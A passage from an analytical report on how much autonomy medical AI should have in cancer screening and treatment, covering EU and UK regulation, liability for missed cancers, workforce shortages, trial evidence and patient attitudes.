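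Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Medical software counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as most of the cancer software in this report does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Even then, the Act will largely exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

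The AI Act does not yet require a human to supervise cancer software, and hospitals will have no such requirement to enforce for at least another twenty months. People supervise Vara's filter today because of its device certificate and the company's own monitoring system.

Article 14 also does not clearly require a human in the loop after that. It ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. It requires people, normally two, to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The Norwegian view that AI might be the only reader of low-risk mammograms therefore fits the text better than the Basque view that the Act forbids this.

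The EU's data protection law could matter sooner, because it already gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An all-clear that no clinician approved might be such a decision. A screening programme could ask each woman for consent, but radiologists would still have to read the mammograms of those who refused.

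### Britain's learner licence

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on healthcare AI in 2025. The commission's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September. In the foreword, the commission's chairs write that people wanted to discuss how the NHS should use AI rather than whether it should, and that patients consistently stressed human oversight.

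The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe in real use, the MHRA would grant it fuller authorisation. The commission also wants regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use, the public to be able to look up safety problems with a particular device, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

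The early stages would probably take place in selected hospitals. *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026) describes proposals to accredit "AI ready" providers and give them earlier access. These hospitals should be better at spotting problems, but they may also have newer machines and more specialists, so good results there might not carry over to hospitals that adopt the software later.

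Regulators would learn little about missed cancers from a mammogram filter's supervised stage unless radiologists kept reading the mammograms it closed. Otherwise, regulators would have to wait up to three years for the next screening round. Suppose the MHRA wanted to be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than 3 cancers per 10,000 closed mammograms. A filter that misses 1.7, the rate in the German PRAIM study, would have only about an even chance of meeting this standard after 50,000 closed mammograms. One site the size of a typical PRAIM site would need more than three and a half years to collect that many, but ten such sites could do it in under five months. The licence is a good idea if many hospitals pool their results, but it would be slow if each system were supervised at a single hospital.

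The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Accepting them doesn't by itself change the law. Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that, as a first step, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of its testing programme, AI Airlock. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after their release.

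The recommendations are in some tension with current practice. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, says that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them, and that the recommendations deliver this. But DERM discharges NHS patients whom no dermatologist has seen. NICE's three-year conditional approval of DERM already resembles a learner licence, except that a hospital can remove human supervision once it is confident in its own practices.

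### Who pays for a missed cancer?

Suppose a 58-year-old woman's mammogram shows a small cancer, but she gets the all-clear. Eighteen months later she finds a lump, and the cancer has spread to her lymph nodes. The table shows whom she would most likely claim against, depending on how the clinic used its software.

| What happened | United States | England | EU, software sold after 9 December 2026 |
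|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed a wrong "normal" | The radiologists or their employer, and perhaps the maker | The NHS trust | The hospital or doctor under national law, and the maker |
| A radiologist dismissed a correct mark | The radiologist or employer | The NHS trust | The hospital or doctor under national law |
| An authorised filter closed the case | No such mammogram product appears to exist | The NHS trust, and perhaps the maker | The maker, and perhaps the hospital |
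| The hospital used an aid as a filter | The hospital | The NHS trust | The hospital |

Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare updates from UK Jurisdiction Taskforce* confirms that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so patients can't sue it. Patients who sue a doctor or hospital usually have to show that their care fell below a reasonable standard and that this harmed them.

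When a radiologist accepts an AI's wrong "normal" result, the main question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Bolam test still applies in Britain. Under this test, doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would have done the same. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against NHS trusts in England, expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, followed guidance and training, or ignored the AI's known limitations.

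If the cancer was obvious, relying on the software's normal result is a poor defence. If it was faint, the woman will probably lose her case, and automation bias could make that more likely. The NHS readers overlooked more of the cancers the software left unmarked when they used it than when they read without it. Once most radiologists use such software, a doctor who overlooks an unmarked cancer may be able to show that most colleagues would have overlooked it too.

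In the second case, the software marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark, so the woman has a record of the correct mark. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the radiologist had worked without AI. That is understandable but often unfair, because a radiologist who dismisses a mark is usually right. In the hypothetical screening programme described earlier, only about 7% of the high scores belonged to women with cancer.

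Browne Jacobson describes clinicians' position as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". The legally safest response for a doctor is to recall more women and record a reason for every disagreement with the AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be ready to explain why they followed or departed from an AI's advice. Good records also help patients, but recalling women mainly to avoid a lawsuit gives many of them a false alarm.

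The third case is the hardest because no doctor made a mistake. A new EU product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It confirms that software is a product and requires its maker to compensate people injured by a defect, even if the maker was careful. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. If a doctor's error contributed to the harm, the maker still owes the patient the full amount and has to recover the doctor's share separately.

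But a missed cancer does not necessarily make the software defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the maker said that its filter misses about 2 cancers per 10,000 closed mammograms, and that figure is accurate, the maker can argue that the woman's cancer was one of the expected misses. If her cancer was faint, she is no worse off than if two careful radiologists had missed it, because she would probably have lost that claim too. If it was obvious, she would have had a strong case against a radiologist, but now has to persuade a court that software with a good average record was defective.

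The new EU rules don't apply in England. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that British law doesn't clearly define AI systems as products. The society fears that clinicians will bear all legal responsibility for a defective system. NHS staff mostly risk their reputations and careers, since the state scheme normally pays compensation. NHS Resolution says its indemnity still applies when staff use AI in unapproved ways.

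NHS trusts are more exposed to liability. Clyde & Co reports that their duty of care is non-delegable, so a trust can't escape it by handing the work to software. The woman would still have to show that the care was substandard, perhaps because the trust ignored a warning that the filter had begun to close more mammograms. The commission wants contracts between makers and hospitals to set out who controls which risks. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says this is partly meant to protect frontline staff. The commission also wants patients to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, but that wouldn't help a woman if the filter had worked as promised.

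The hospital's position is weakest in the fourth case, where it used assistive AI to filter images so that radiologists didn't read them all. The maker can point to its instructions, which required radiologists to read every image, and the hospital has to explain why it ignored those instructions.

Even if the mistake is clear, the woman has to show that the delay harmed her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor wrongly dismissed a patient's lump as harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost the case because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance. Whether the law allows this can matter more to a patient than whether a doctor or a program missed the cancer.

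### Should developers pay?

The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. They should carry suitable insurance and write the responsibility into their contracts. If an employer or insurer forces a doctor to use an AI system and prevents the doctor from reducing the risk, the association wants that employer or insurer to be liable.

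The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in this answer, but its reasoning is sound. A doctor can't prevent an error in a case they never see, while a developer can correct the model at every site and spread the cost of compensation across all its customers. That cost might be bearable. If a filter misses 1.7 cancers per 10,000 mammograms it closes, one in ten of those patients wins a claim, and the average payment is $500,000, the developer would need to add $8.50 to the price of each closed mammogram, or $85 if every patient won. These payments are invented, but they show that the rule for which missed cancers qualify for compensation can determine whether a filter saves any money.

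But the principle depends on a good definition of "autonomous". The association's own payment codes classify software as autonomous, at Level I, when it recommends a treatment and then waits for a physician to act. It would be odd to make the developer solely liable when an oncologist has read that recommendation, had time to reject it and signed it. Hospitals should also bear some of the liability for a filter that acts alone. When an update to a mammography machine shifts the software's scores, the hospital knows about the update before the developer does. Even if the developer pays for every error, it can't correct one it hasn't heard about.

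## Would more autonomy serve patients better?

More autonomy would most help patients who are waiting for a specialist to read a scan or make a decision. It would do little for those waiting for a scanner, an operation or a drug. What the AI would decide also matters, because a patient might be happy for software to read her scan but still want a person to help her choose a treatment.

### What does a delay cost?

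The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortfall of 2,313 full-time posts, and forecasts that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2030. In 2025, 22% of patients waited more than six weeks for a scan, against a target of 1%. The college's *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* reports a 17% shortfall of clinical oncologists, who treat cancer with both radiotherapy and drugs. In England, 69% of patients started their first treatment within 62 days of referral, against a target of 85%. Among patients whose first treatment was radiotherapy, 40% started within 62 days.

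Shortages are far worse in poorer countries. *Cancer workforce*, a 2026 report by Hricak, Ward and colleagues for *The Lancet Oncology*, estimates that one in three cancers worldwide goes undiagnosed. It projects that by 2050 the world will be short of about 100 million cancer workers, including 16 million in radiology and pathology. Africa and Asia would account for 664,000 of the 725,000 missing radiologists, and North America for about 2,000, according to Radiology Business' *‘Cancer crisis’*.

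If AI handled more cases alone, specialists could see other patients sooner. The benefit depends on how much harm waiting does. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies of 1.27 million patients and found that each four-week delay to surgery raised the risk of death by 6% to 8%. The table compares its figures for breast surgery with those from *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* and *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* (Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues, 2025).

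| Delay | Breast surgery | Colorectal cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8% higher risk of death | 12% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 17% | 24% | 1% |
| 12 weeks | 26% | 39% | 1% |

These are relative increases. If 12% of women would die after prompt breast surgery, as Hanna and colleagues assume, a four-week delay would cause about 9 more deaths per 1,000 women.

The lung cancer figures don't prove that waiting is harmless. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, and those patients die sooner despite prompt treatment. In one of the lung studies, a four-week delay was associated with about a one-third lower risk of death, and waiting surely doesn't protect patients that much. The opposite bias is also possible, since poor or frail patients may both wait longer and die sooner. Randomised evidence is scarce, but *Further assessment of structural and social determinant of health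 effects* cites a trial in oesophageal cancer in which patients assigned to wait 10 to 12 weeks for treatment had worse survival than those who waited 4 to 6 weeks. Long delays therefore probably cause deaths in at least some cancers, though the exact number is uncertain.

We can use the breast surgery figures to estimate when a human check takes too long. If the whole effect is causal, a week's delay leads to about 2 extra deaths per 1,000 women, and a day's delay to about 0.3. Suppose an AI agent's treatment plans contain a fatal mistake for 2 patients in 1,000, and a doctor would catch half of these. Review would then prevent 1 death per 1,000 patients, which justifies a same-day check but not one that adds a week to every patient's wait. In this case, a hospital should try to speed up the review before it considers abolishing it.

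### Is the doctor the bottleneck?

A British trial, LungIMPACT, tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the AI moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the reporting queue.

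| Median time from X-ray | Usual order | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

(The CT figure is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes people who turned out not to have cancer.)

Only the time to the report changed significantly. Software that reported X-rays without a human could cut the remaining 34 hours to minutes, but those hours are only about 3% of the 44 days to diagnosis.

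An earlier trial got much better results without AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022) found that time to diagnosis halved when radiographers, the staff who usually take X-rays, reported them immediately. Woznitza and colleagues, some of whom ran that trial, say it fell from 63 days to 32. This was probably mainly because patients with suspicious X-rays could have a CT scan the same day. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days.

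An autonomous system could book the CT itself, but it would have to be selective. Expert reviewers examined the X-rays on which the LungIMPACT software and the original report disagreed, and judged more than 11,000 of the opacities the software had marked to be false alarms. The patients in the trial had 13,347 CT scans altogether, so scanning everyone with one of these false alarms could nearly double demand and lengthen the queue.

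The software might save more time by detecting cancers that people miss. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that a person had reported as normal but the AI flagged as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both found something wrong. In some of these patients, the AI may have flagged something other than the tumour. This use is still promising, but it doesn't require autonomy, because a radiologist could take a second look at those X-rays.

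In radiotherapy, AI is already saving doctors time. The oncology census found that 81% of British cancer centres use it to outline tumours or organs, and 76% of those say it has reduced their workload. But patients may not start treatment any sooner, because outlining software can't do other necessary work, such as positioning them under the beam. One head of service blamed a ten-week wait for radiotherapy on a recruitment freeze and the loss of a quarter of the radiography and physics posts.

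Budget limits also contribute to the shortage of radiologists. In 2025, the NHS spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to report scans. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that this would pay for 3,033 consultants, more than the whole shortfall. That year, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze. The college has an interest in this argument because it represents radiologists, and hospitals can only hire radiologists who have been trained. But the figures weaken the claim that autonomous AI is the only way to address the shortage.

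Skin cancer is probably where autonomy shortens waits most directly, since each patient whom DERM discharges correctly frees a dermatologist's appointment for someone else.

### Where there is no specialist

In much of the world, the alternative to AI is no expert opinion. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Globally 1 in 3 cancer cases may never be diagnosed* projects that by 2050, 67.4% of people with cancer in western Africa would die undiagnosed, compared with 0.9% in western Europe. Although a program that missed a fifth of cancers would be unacceptable as the only reader in Norway, in a region without radiologists it could still find four-fifths of the cancers in the scans it read.

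The shortage of radiologists is the best argument for autonomy, but it also makes autonomous software harder to supervise. Software that works in a well-staffed hospital may do worse in a clinic with older machines and different patients. Because radiologists were reading the same images, researchers in London and Grampian noticed that a mammography AI was recalling too many women. A clinic without a radiologist can't make that comparison or return to human reading when a check fails. Britain has a milder shortage, with 30% too few radiologists in teaching hospitals and 43% too few in small acute hospitals.

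Testing the software where people will use it, as the ARCHERY trial did with radiotherapy planning, would help. In a commentary described in the Medical University of Vienna's *Cancer Workforce and AI*, Helmut Prosch and Georg Langs go further and argue that developers should design AI with the communities that lack specialists. Their reason is that the greatest gains will come from reorganising care rather than automating parts of it.

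The threshold for flagging women also has to suit the clinic's capacity for further tests. Suppose a region screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer, and the software flags 1,000 women, including 54 of the 60. If the region can offer further tests to only 200 women and picks them at random from those flagged, it will find about 11 of the cancers. It would do better to raise the threshold so that the software flags only the 200 women with the highest scores, although that threshold would be much too high for a programme with more capacity.

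Finding a cancer helps only if treatment follows. NDTV reports that, in a model by Hricak's group, giving every country enough diagnostic and imaging staff would cut cancer deaths by 7.6%, while giving every country enough staff of all kinds would cut them by about 40%. Diagnostic AI could deliver only part of the 7.6%, because someone still has to take the scans and biopsies. *Delayed treatment initiation is associated with worse survival in screening-detected patients*, a study of upper digestive tract cancers in rural China, found that people whose cancer was found by screening had worse survival if they started treatment more than 30 days after diagnosis.

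Many patients can't get that treatment. UN News (2026) reports that 87% of women with breast cancer survive at least five years in high-income countries, compared with about 42% in low-income countries. Fewer than one in three countries include cancer care in their universal health coverage. Where treatment is unaffordable, a woman who is screened could learn that she has cancer several months earlier and have to pay for the tests, but still not be treated.

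Hricak's group still wants a human in the loop, according to King's College London's *Global cancer workforce shortage could reach 100 million by 2050, report warns* (2026). Requiring that human to be a radiologist would keep AI out of the places that need it most. The radiographers in the 2022 trial reported X-rays about as accurately as local radiologists. A trained radiographer or nurse could check the software's results and send the difficult ones to a specialist elsewhere. That seems a better first step than full autonomy, at least where such staff exist.

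### Could a patient leave the choice to AI?

Some people would keep a doctor in charge of treatment even if an AI chose more accurately. Their best reason is that accurate predictions can't determine what a patient should want. For example, many women with early breast cancer can choose between having the breast removed and having a smaller operation followed by radiotherapy. Even if an AI predicted the results of each perfectly, the right choice would still depend on how much the woman minds losing her breast or travelling to hospital for weeks of treatment.

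An AI could ask the patient about her values in her own language, for as long as she liked, and come back to the subject the next day. Tumour boards spend only a few minutes on each patient, who usually isn't there. So the argument from values shows that the patient has to take part in the decision, but not that a doctor does.

However, people often don't know what they would accept until someone has talked it through with them, and how a question is asked can influence the answer. Doctors influence patients too, but a widely used AI could push thousands in the same direction. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) interviewed or surveyed 20 people in Britain, mostly from minority or marginalised groups. The participants worried about losing autonomy, and about AI excluding people because of language, disability or cost. If an AI misinterprets what a patient says because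 of their accent, it may record the wrong preference and act on it.

Consent raises a similar problem. In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 of 42 participants thought it important for a provider to explain how an AI result had led to a decision. One insisted on giving permission first, "even if it’s 100% accurate". Patients may not accept an AI's explanation of a treatment as a substitute for a doctor's, even if the AI can explain it better than a hurried doctor. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* asked surgical patients to choose between more accurate information from an AI alone and less accurate information from a doctor. On average they preferred the doctor, including in the groups that had used ChatGPT during their consultation.

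Letting patients who feel differently choose the AI would respect their wishes, provided they had a real alternative. If a patient can get an answer from the AI today but must wait ten weeks to see a doctor, she may choose the AI more because of the wait than because she prefers it. Even so, refusing to offer the AI would leave her no option but to wait.

The last objection is that someone must answer for the result. A hospital or developer could accept liability without checking each case, but an injured patient may also want someone to explain the decision. A doctor who made the decision can do that, but a doctor's signature on the AI's plan doesn't meet the objection if the doctor signed without reading it.

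These arguments are much stronger for treatment than for reading scans, because whether a mammogram shows a tumour doesn't depend on what the woman wants. Her values do affect how many false alarms she would accept to find one more cancer, but screening programmes already decide that for everyone.

### What people say they want

Most people prefer a doctor who uses AI to AI alone. Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025), in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, surveyed 1,518 people in Britain. About 60% did not support AI alone diagnosing cancer or ruling it out, while 97% supported a pathologist doing so with AI's help. The survey went out on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a later review, found the same preference among cancer patients, although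 some would trust AI alone, particularly if it were more accurate.

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, 71.4% preferred hospitals and clinics that use AI. This general approval doesn't mean they would accept a diagnosis that no doctor had checked.

Surveys like these don't account for the longer wait or higher bill that may come with having both a doctor and an AI in a real health service. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would rather have an AI's answer today or a doctor's in six weeks.

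Experiments suggest that some of the reluctance is a reaction to the AI label. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which researchers offered people a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a human was to make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer was, although the researchers gave the same accuracy for both. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), 1,455 people judged replies to patients' messages. Participants slightly preferred the replies that AI had written, but were less satisfied when they learned that the author was an AI. Hiding the label would raise satisfaction but deny patients the chance to object.

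Oncologists tend to like AI that assists them. At British cancer centres that introduced AI, 84% of heads of service reported a positive effect. They were mostly judging software whose outlines an oncologist still checks, so their reports are weak evidence about more autonomous AI.

*AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a panel at an American conference agreed that AI should assist clinicians, not replace them. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist at Tennessee Oncology, said she would never let an agent place orders for her. If her name is on an order, she said, "I should be responsible for that order". Blakely practises in a rural area and now sees cancers she once rarely treated, so she relies on OpenEvidence, a literature search tool, which eases the shortage of expertise while leaving the decisions to her.

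The panel disagreed more about routine tasks. Samyukta Mullangi, who works for OpenEvidence, thought that daily check-ins with patients, or drug dose adjustments under a fixed protocol, could justify some autonomy. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network replied that the clinician would still be liable if an agent failed to pass on a serious symptom. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology doesn't expect AI to make clinical decisions alone within five years. He may be right about American oncology practices, but DERM already makes such decisions in England.

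### What patients already do

Many patients already consult AI without waiting for their doctors. Flinn (2026) reports in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* that, according to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about one in three adults had used AI for health information in the past year.

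Joel Granoff, a healthcare consultant in Texas, used ChatGPT for a second opinion. An MRI had shown a suspicious spot in his prostate, but a biopsy didn't confirm cancer and his doctor suggested waiting. Granoff gave ChatGPT his records, and its response was that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area. He does have prostate cancer. The case is impressive, but articles are less likely to feature patients who had a needless second biopsy because of a chatbot's advice.

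Chatbots can also lead patients to refuse treatment. One of Blakely's patients refused an iron preparation after a chatbot warned of low phosphate, a complication Blakely had never seen. Low phosphate is a recognised side effect of some iron infusions, so the warning may have been sound, but the patient still needed someone to weigh that risk against the harm of going without iron.

This behaviour doesn't contradict the surveys. Granoff still needed a doctor to take another biopsy, and most people who consult a chatbot haven't given up their doctor. Some use it to arrange care rather than to get medical advice. Peter Yang, whose mother may have a recurrence of breast cancer, expected AI to help mainly with researching the disease, but found it most useful for working out whom to call about referrals.

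The KFF poll also found that one in five people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider. That is about one in 15 American adults. They may not have access to the combination of doctor and AI that most people prefer.
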